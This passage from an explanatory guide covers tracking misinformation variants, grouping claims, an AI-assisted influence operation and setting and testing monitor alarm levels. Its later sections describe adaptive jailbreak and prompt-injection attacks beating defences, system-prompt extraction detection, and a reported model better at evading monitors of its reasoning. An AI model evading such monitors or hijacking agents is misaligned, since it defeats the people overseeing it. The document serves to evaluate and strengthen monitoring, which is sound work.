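Probes also need access to the model's internal numbers. A company can probe its own agents, but in a market where each seller's agent belongs to a different firm, the market's operator normally sees only what the agents write and do.

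## Linking variants into a history

A match connects only two messages. Finding out when the Northfield claim first appeared, how its wording changed and whether it is still spreading requires joining many matches into one record. The usual method is to link any two messages that match, then group all the messages the links connect. Messages A and C can end up in the same group without matching each other if both match B. A monitor can therefore follow a message even after it has changed too much for a direct comparison to match it with the original, but one bad link can also join unrelated messages.

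### Phrase graphs

Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2009) linked variants of quotations in a project called MemeTracker. They collected 90 million news articles and blog posts from August to October 2008, during a US presidential campaign, and extracted 112 million quotations. Many were pieces of the same remark. When Sarah Palin accused Barack Obama of "palling around with terrorists", some sites printed only that phrase and others printed a sentence of almost 30 words.

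The researchers arranged the quotations in a phrase graph:

1. Each different quotation is a point.
2. An arrow runs from a shorter quotation to any longer one that contains it, allowing for small differences in wording.
3. Each arrow has a weight, which is higher if the wording is closer and the longer quotation is more common.
4. A program deletes arrows until each group has a single quotation at its end, to which all the others lead. It tries to delete as little total weight as possible.

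The last step deals with fragments that fit more than one source. Suppose "ten times the legal limit" occurs in both the Northfield claim and a police statement about a drunk driver. The fragment has an arrow to each, so the claim and the statement would be in one group unless the program deleted an arrow. If the arrows have weights of 6 and 2, it deletes the one with weight 2. Finding the best set of deletions is NP-hard (at least as hard as the satisfiability problem in Spinellis's proof), and there were millions of quotations, so the researchers used an approximate method.

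The arrows in a phrase graph run from shorter phrases to longer ones. The shorter phrase isn't always the later one, so the order of events has to come from publication dates. Like other methods that compare shared words, phrase graphs miss paraphrases and translations, but this matters less for quotations, which people tend to copy fairly exactly.

### Repeated fact-checks in 95 languages

Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution*, matched claims by comparing embeddings instead of shared words. They collected 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages and embedded the claim in each one with a model trained on 109 languages. They linked two claims if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.875 and treated each connected group as one claim.

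By this rule, 11.7% of fact-checks (more than 21,000, in about 8,400 groups) shared a claim with at least one other. The percentage appears to cover only the two years from March 2020, for which the data was most complete. It also overstates the repeated work, because the first check in each group isn't a repeat. With an average of 2.52 fact-checks per group, the share that repeated an earlier check was 11.7% × (1 − 1/2.52), or about 7%.

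About a third of the repeated claims (33.79%) appeared in more than one language. To see whether language mattered, the researchers kept all the links and assigned languages to the claims at random. Groups of linked claims stayed within one language far more often with their real languages than with the random ones. Of the claims that crossed languages, 80.7% stayed within one language family, though a family can be broad, since English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi are all Indo-European.

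The journal version, *Lost in translation* (2025), has slightly different figures. It covers 264,487 fact-checks, of which 10.26% were repeats, and 32.26% of the repeated claims crossed languages.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.8, 32.4% of fact-checks matched at least one other, and at 0.9 only 7.1% did. Quelle and colleagues chose 0.875 partly because the average distance between groups was greatest there. They also found that fact-checks in the same group usually had the same verdict, but this is weak evidence for the grouping because most fact-checked claims are false anyway.

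The best evidence came from experts, who compared the two least similar claims in each of 100 random groups. Early rounds showed that publishers' names and stock phrases were affecting the groups, so the researchers removed 84 such phrases. In the final round, the two claims were different in 7 of the 100 groups.

That result probably overstates how well the method works on large groups. If the average group has 2.52 members, at least 48% of groups must be pairs, and a pair has no chain in which errors could build up. The test also couldn't find repeats that the method had failed to link.

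### How far a claim drifts

Linked claims always have a similarity above 0.875, so Quelle and colleagues looked for change among pairs of claims in the same group that were not directly linked. The average similarity of these pairs fell from 0.80 for claims checked close together in time to 0.73 for claims checked a year apart. A monitor that compared new messages only with the original, at the same threshold, would miss every variant not directly linked to it. If the monitor also keeps the variants it finds, each one can help it recognise the next.

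The researchers also traced the shortest path of links between the two least similar claims in each group. Each extra step lowered their similarity by about 0.06. After controlling for the number of steps, each extra language lowered it by only 0.002, about a thirtieth as much. The paper's conclusion that claims change more when they cross languages is statistically sound, but these figures show that the additional change is tiny. Controlling for the number of steps may hide some of the effect, since a translated claim may need more steps to connect it to the original.

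Part of the drift may come from wrong links rather than real change. Fact-checkers also rewrite the claims they check, so some of the changes may be theirs. Following the original posts would avoid this, but platforms often remove them.

In Quelle and colleagues' data, most repeats came quickly, with 56% of links joining fact-checks published within a week of each other. A monitor can therefore compare a new claim with recent ones first, but it shouldn't exclude old ones, because rumours can return after months.

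### When a chain joins different claims

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, and angles can add up along a chain. A similarity of 0.875 corresponds to an angle of about 29°. If every link turns the embedding by that much in the same direction, the ends of a chain with n links have a similarity of

cos(n × 29°)

That is 0.53 after two links and 0.05 after three, which is close to a right angle. The rule can therefore group two claims with almost no measured similarity if two others connect them.

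This is the worst case. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so successive changes will often go in unrelated directions. If each change is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the similarities multiply instead, giving 0.875ⁿ.

| Links between the ends | Similarity if all turns go the same way | Similarity if the turns are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
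| 3 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 0.59 |

The averages of 0.73 to 0.80 that Quelle and colleagues measured are much closer to the right-hand column. But a rumour that gets more dramatic with each retelling does keep moving in one direction:

- The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit.
- Northfield's reservoir has dangerous levels of lead.
- Northfield's water is dangerous.
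- Northfield's water is making people ill.

Each sentence is close to the next, and a historian of the rumour would want all four. A fact-checker who has measured the lead can't use the result to judge whether the last sentence is true, because bacteria could be making the people ill.

A single wrong link merges two groups completely, so the monitor is especially likely to merge large groups by mistake. These groups contain the claims that matter most, because many people repeat them. Suppose 40 messages repeat the Northfield claim and 30 repeat a similar claim about Eastbrook. There are 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs of messages across the two groups. If the monitor wrongly links one such pair in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

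A message that makes two claims can also join unrelated messages, even when every match is correct. For example, "There is lead in the Northfield reservoir and the mayor has resigned" matches messages about the lead and messages about the mayor, so it links the two groups.

### Keeping groups apart

One remedy is to compare each new message with the original as well as with the latest variant. A monitor might require a similarity of at least 0.875 to some member of the group and at least 0.7 to the original. This will miss descendants of the original that have changed a lot. If the second threshold were 0.75, the monitor could well miss many of the older variants, since the average similarity after a year is 0.73. The method also requires identifying the original, and the earliest message collected may already be a distorted copy.

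Limiting the length of chains is simpler. If every member must be within two links of the original, no member's similarity to the original can fall below 0.53. But a long-lived rumour will then be split into several histories. The result also depends on which messages survive, since deleting one post can turn a path of two links into a path of three. The strictest rule requires every pair in a group to match directly, which prevents chaining but also removes most of the benefit of a history.

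People can also review the groups and split those that mix claims. Reading the two least similar members of each of Quelle and colleagues' 8,400 groups would take about 140 hours at a minute per group. Starting with large groups held together by a single link makes more sense. If cutting one link would divide 70 messages into 40 and 30, a reviewer only has to read the two messages it joins. This requires the monitor to store each link with its date and score, not just a group number for each message.

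A loose group of variants is fine for studying how a rumour spread, as long as the fact-checker compares a message directly with the checked claim before requesting a correction.

### A test collection for grouping

Until recently, researchers could inspect groups of claims but had no large dataset of reference groupings to score them against. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga, 2025) provides three datasets for this purpose. The largest contains 85,300 fact-checked claims in 78 languages, divided into 30,900 groups. The other two each have about 1,200 claims in just under 200 groups.

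They built the largest from a collection of 204,000 claims:

1. For each claim, a search by embedding found its nearest neighbour. This gave 162,000 different pairs.
2. Three language models judged whether the claims in each pair were the same, except where one was an exact translation of the other. The researchers kept only the 54,000 or so pairs that all three accepted.
3. They joined these pairs into connected groups.
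4. They looked for groups that should have been one, by searching for similar groups and having the models judge a claim from each.

The models' answers agreed less often in the last step, on 41% to 69% of pairs compared with 77% to 80% before. Relaxing the requirement for unanimous answers led to wrong merges. Even with that requirement, the largest group may be wrong, because its claims about Russian attacks in Ukraine have similar descriptions but may refer to different events. The models were given only the text, so their answers couldn't take into account whether two posts came with different pictures.

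Panchendrarajan and colleagues then tested standard grouping programs. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the program and the answer key agree, across every pair of claims, on which pairs belong together. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. ClaimCheck and ClaimMatch are the small collections.

| Program | ClaimCheck | ClaimMatch | Largest collection | Groups found in the largest |
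|---|---|---|---|---|
| agglomerative clustering | 0.723 | 0.591 | 0.574 | 27,853 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.794 | 0.584 | 0.007 | 10,599 |
| affinity propagation | 0.806 | 0.680 | not run | not run |
| Birch | 0.551 | 0.269 | 0.071 | 32,034 |

Agglomerative clustering starts with every claim on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. It was the only method that worked on the largest collection. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of embeddings, did well on a thousand claims, but on 85,000 it found only a third of the correct number of groups. Affinity propagation needed too much time and memory to run at that size. Birch found nearly the right number of groups but put the wrong claims in them.

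On the largest collection, HDBSCAN had a V-measure, another common score, of 0.837 but an adjusted Rand index of only 0.007. V-measure has no correction for chance and tends to be high whenever there are thousands of small groups.

Some errors came from missing knowledge. A program separated "Tedros Adhanom was arrested by Interpol" from a claim about the arrest of the "WHO Chief", who is the same man. It also merged two unrelated claims because both were about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Whether other cases are errors depends on what counts as the same claim. The answer key groups the claim that Tedros was arrested with a statement that a satirical article had "reported" the arrest, although that statement can be true even if he was never arrested.

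Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, tried to improve the embeddings by training an existing model, BGE-M3, on 28,000 matching pairs. The average similarity of matching claims rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, but the average for non-matching claims fell from 0.58 to 0.48, leaving a wider gap for a threshold. With agglomerative clustering, the adjusted Rand index rose from 0.845 to 0.906 on ClaimCheck and from 0.644 to 0.762 on ClaimMatch. On 42,400 claims from the largest collection, mostly about Covid-19, it rose only from 0.610 to 0.625.

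Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga had a program choose the distance limit separately for each collection, which raised BGE-M3's scores above those in the 2025 tests even without this training. On ClaimCheck, this helped more than the new embeddings did. It is also easier for a monitor to adopt, because the program can pick the limit that gives compact, well-separated groups without an answer key.

Even a perfect score on the largest collection would show only that a program's answers matched those of three language models, combined by a rule. The collection also excludes every claim without a match, more than half of the original 204,000, so it can't test whether a monitor would leave such claims unlinked, as it should.

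### Nearly 100 articles under seven names

Investigators often have to connect messages that don't repeat one another at all. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes an Iranian operation that the company called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

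Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the operators gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's contributor guidelines, approved its suggested changes, and had it write an e-mail to the editor. One column, by "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached a weekly newspaper in Florida through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and didn't check who Hoskins was.

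Several kinds of evidence connect the articles to one another and to Iran:

| Connection | Evidence | From text or accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| one article to another | the same invented byline | the name printed with the text |
| articles to the operators | drafts and e-mails to editors in ChatGPT | text, visible only through the accounts |
| operators to Iran | apparent origin, mostly Persian prompts, use of VPNs to hide their location | accounts |
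| "Hoskins" to Iran | location information on social media profiles | accounts |
| "Michael Harrison" to an earlier campaign | the same name | a name already known from accounts |

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

Matching by meaning would have been a poor way to find this operation. The articles were mostly about the war and American policy, so their claims would also match those of many honest writers. As Mina points out, the arguments weren't necessarily false, but the operation misled readers about who wrote them. Comparing text is more useful for finding articles that one outlet has copied from another. It could also reveal an eighth invented journalist if OpenAI searched the web for articles resembling the drafts in the operators' accounts. Krishna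 and colleagues proposed the reverse, starting with a text and searching stored outputs for a match.

The bylines are a convenient way to link articles but aren't safe to use alone. "Alice Johnson" and "Michael Harrison" are common names, and grouping articles by byline alone would implicate real people who share those names. The operators can also change a name more easily than they can replace what supports it, such as social media profiles and a list of earlier articles for an editor to find.

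Only OpenAI could see the prompts and drafts, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. The company did not name the people or organisation responsible. It found few likes, views or replies on the social media comments the same operators generated in batches. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that isn't a count of readers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, of the Russian and Iranian campaigns it examined, those that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

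## Setting the alarm level and testing the monitor

A monitor usually produces a score, whether it compares fragments, embeddings or a model's internal activity, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. This choice is difficult mainly because the messages it is meant to detect are rare.

### How rarity lowers precision

At Full Fact's 2021 volumes, a day with 60 recent fact-checks and 100,000 new sentences produces 6 million pairs to compare. If 50 of them are true matches, a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% finds 45 but also raises about 6,000 false alarms. Its precision is 45/6,045, or about 0.7%.

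If a share p of all items are true matches, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When matches are rare, half the alarms are true only if f is about p × r. Here that is 0.00075%, or one false alarm in about 133,000 harmless pairs. Improving recall hardly helps, because a monitor that found all 50 matches at the old false positive rate would still have a precision of only 0.8%.

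Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects intrusions. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Several of the detectors he reviewed had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

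Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most people would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. A false alarm therefore takes time to read and also makes the reader more likely to ignore the next true one.

Accuracy hides the problem, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about more than 99.999% of Full Fact's pairs. AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a monitor scores 1% of harmless pairs above every true match and ranks all the others correctly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but any alarm level low enough to catch a single match also produces 60,000 false alarms.

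### Adding stages

No single stage has to reach 0.00075%. Suppose a language model examines the 6,045 pairs from the first stage and accepts 43 of the 45 true matches and 1% of the false ones. A fact-checker then has 103 pairs to read, which takes less than two hours at a minute each, compared with about 100 hours for all 6,045. Recall falls slightly, from 90% to 86%.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of steps for monitoring AI agents inside the company. It starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to the cases that remain.

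In the example, multiplying the two false positive rates gives 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%. This is valid only if the 1% is the second stage's error rate on pairs that the first stage wrongly accepted. In many of those pairs the two texts are very similar, as with the Northfield fact-check and the Eastbrook sentence. If the second stage wrongly accepts 20% of the false matches it receives, the fact-checker gets about 1,200 false alarms and precision is only 3.5%.

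Having several models vote has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about one pair in 25,000.

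Kohli converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

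Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the latest. But better models may still share errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

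Shared errors are hard to find without correct answers to compare against. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions in the models' answers, which can show that at least some errors are shared. But models that consistently make the same mistake leave no contradiction to find. For example, judges that all treat every rebuttal as a repeat will agree perfectly. A second stage that checks a different kind of evidence, such as names and numbers, would probably help more than a third judge.

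### Choosing the level by the action

The right alarm level depends on what happens after the alarm. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of missing a true match, and q the probability that this particular item is a match. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q × M. Acting is therefore better when

q > F / (F + M)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the levels can be.

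| Action | Result of a false alarm | Result of a miss | F : M | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| show the pair to a fact-checker | a minute's wasted reading | a false claim goes uncorrected | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| reply to a tipline user automatically | one person gets an irrelevant fact-check | one person gets no answer | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| label a public post | readers distrust an accurate post | readers believe a false one | 3 : 1 | 75% |
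| remove a public post | an accurate post disappears | a false one stays up | 19 : 1 | 95% |
| rewrite a message between AI agents | the wording suffers, and a detail may change | a hidden instruction arrives | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| block a possible weapon recipe | a user loses one answer | people may die | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |

One monitor can use several of these levels at once, as Kazemi and colleagues' system did when it left the weaker matches to fact-checkers.

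The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but each one can do more harm when there are many. Among answers that only just reach the 0.1% level, 999 out of 1,000 blocks would be mistakes. A few mistaken blocks are a nuisance, but thousands could make the system useless to chemists. The developer would then need a better monitor or a gentler first response, such as sending the answer to a second classifier.

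The formula also needs a true probability, which a monitor's score may not be. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of matches and non-matches gives a pair a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Full Fact's stream has about 120,000 non-matches for every match. If the pairs are otherwise like those in the training data, the correct odds are 99 to 120,000, a probability of about 0.08%. At the costs in the table, a pair with that probability isn't worth even showing to a fact-checker.

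### Holding out whole families

Choosing a level this way requires knowing the monitor's error rates, which come from testing. The tester first decides which examples the monitor may learn from. A random split may put one paraphrase of the Northfield claim in the training data and another in the test, so all versions of a claim, or all attacks of one type, should go on the same side of the split.

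In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In the usual kind of test, where the training and test sets both contain prompts from every dataset, the AUROC was 0.996. When he held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, it fell to 0.912. The chance that a randomly chosen harmless prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

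The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time, and because 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, the source often revealed whether a prompt was malicious. But accuracy also dropped substantially on datasets with both kinds of prompt when they were held out of training. Across six datasets that Fomin tested both with and without training on them, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points lower when the dataset was held out.

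Some monitors pass this test easily. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. Its developers held out each of four families of attack in turn, and AdvGuard still detected 99.98% of attacks on average. But all four families have the same aim, so they may be more alike than their names suggest. The developers also split the harmless prompts into separate sets for training, validation and the final test. This matters because an alarm level chosen on the test data will look better than it is.

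A tester who splits the data at random into training and test sets may conclude that the monitor can handle new kinds of variant when it has only learned to recognise familiar ones.

### Checking the variants and separating the results

The next step is to confirm that each test variant still carries the message, as Magomere and colleagues did by having a model check its own edited claims. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 variants, including 30 that no longer make the claim but use the same words. If the other 70 do make the claim, the monitor flagged 50 of them, so its recall is 71%. Without the check, its recall would appear to be 80%. The 30 should count as false alarms.

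Testers of attacks often make the opposite mistake of crediting a monitor with blocking an attempt that was too garbled to produce anything harmful. Automatic scoring doesn't rule this out, because the program that judges success can be fooled. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked every successful attack by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Testers should report results separately for each type of change and each language. If a test has 90 English variants and 10 Spanish ones, a monitor that finds 95% of the English and 30% of the Spanish has an overall recall of 88.5%. Someone who sees only that figure would have no reason to suspect that a Spanish translation is likely to get through. Ten variants are also too few for a reliable figure, since one more miss lowers the Spanish recall by ten points.

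Averages can also hide which failures matter most. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether instructions hidden in e-mails or files could make an AI agent work for an attacker. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five malicious tasks, but success rates varied widely between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI warns that even a low success rate on the most damaging task deserves attention.

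### Including harmless look-alikes

A test needs two sets of harmless material. A random sample of the real stream shows how many false alarms to expect each day. A set of look-alikes, such as denials, jokes and the same statement about another place, shows what causes them. Results for the two sets should be reported separately, because look-alikes are far more common in the second set than in the real stream.

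The random sample has to be very large. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless items is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no false alarms can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3/n. AdvGuard raised no false alarms, but each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the results are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. To show that a monitor meets the 0.00075% rate needed for Full Fact's stream, a tester would have to see no false alarms in 400,000 harmless pairs.

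Harmless items also need to change between training and testing. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarms did not rise, and he suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary network traffic. A monitor trained on a narrow range of normal activity raises few false alarms in such a test but more when people start talking about something new, so the test understates its false positive rate.

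### Letting the tester adapt

In the tests so far, the tester chooses all the variants before running the monitor. To imitate a sender who adapts, the tester must be able to revise the variants after each result.

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and agent hijacking, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly every attack. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Four of the 12 were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Participants in a competition of more than 500 people found successful attacks in every scenario the researchers evaluated.

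These rates are probably higher than an ordinary sender would achieve. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and most senders can't see a detector's score or keep trying without risking their accounts. Still, a defence isn't very secure if someone could break it with a day's work.

CAISI found a similar gap when its testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time against an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in three other simulated environments, so their success wasn't just due to a weakness in a few tasks.

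*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time on adaptive ones. Some of this increase may come from harder cases, because the fixed test had 420 cases, while the adaptive test used 40 from a "vulnerable subset".

Testers should also report how many attempts they made. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80% rate suggests that some cases were much more resistant than others, which a single average would not show.

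Multiplying the stages' error rates is also less reliable when the sender adapts. A sender who keeps trying until a message passes every stage is searching for the cases in which the stages fail together. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors did not solve this problem, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Automated testers are cheaper than people but less inventive. In one set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. CAISI recommends public competitions for this reason, and has helped analyse one in which people attacked 13 leading models. The prize programmes for Anthropic's classifiers were similar adaptive tests.

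The sender may also be the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI said the evidence of evasion by the predecessor came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade.

A tester who skips this step may expect the recall measured on fixed variants to hold against an adaptive sender.

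### Measuring the whole system

A detector's recall is not the same as the protection the whole system gives, as the StegoGuard-LM experiments showed. Suppose a monitor examines 95% of traffic and flags 90% of the harmful messages it examines. Reviewers confirm 80% of those alarms, and the system acts on 90% of the confirmed ones in time. It then stops

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 62%

of harmful messages. Each share has to be measured on what the previous step passed on. Anyone who reads the detector's 90% recall as 90% protection will be wrong about more than a quarter of all harmful messages.

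Once the monitor is in use, false alarms are easy to count because someone reads them, but misses are very hard to find. In the Full Fact example, five of the nearly 6 million pairs that raise no alarm are missed matches. A person checking those pairs at random would read about 1.2 million for each miss. Checking pairs that scored just below the alarm level is more practical, although it won't find a match with a very low score. Testers can also add known variants to the stream and count how many lead to a correction.

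OpenAI tests the monitors for its own agents on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

### A checklist for a claimed result

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
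| What did the testers count as a match, and what action follows an alarm? | The definition suits a different action, such as removal instead of review. |
| How many harmless items are there for each true match in real use? | The test had equal numbers, and nobody recalculated the precision. |
| How many false alarms will there be each day, and who will read them? | The report gives only accuracy or AUROC. |
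| How many harmless items were in the test? | With no false alarms in n items, the true rate could still be 3/n. |
| Did the testers hold out whole families of variants? | They split related items at random. |
| Did they choose the alarm level before the final test? | They chose the level that gave the best test result. |
| Did someone check that the variants still carried the message? | A program made and scored them, with no human sample. |
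| What was the worst result for any type of change or language? | There is only an average, or the worst group has very few items. |
| Which harmless look-alikes did the test include? | Most of the non-matches were about unrelated subjects. |
| Could the testers see the monitor's answers and try again? | They used a fixed list of old attacks, or did not report the number of attempts. |
| Did they test each stage on what the earlier stages passed? | They multiplied error rates from separate tests. |
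| What share of harmful messages did the whole system stop? | The figure leaves out unexamined traffic, late alarms or reviewers' mistakes. |
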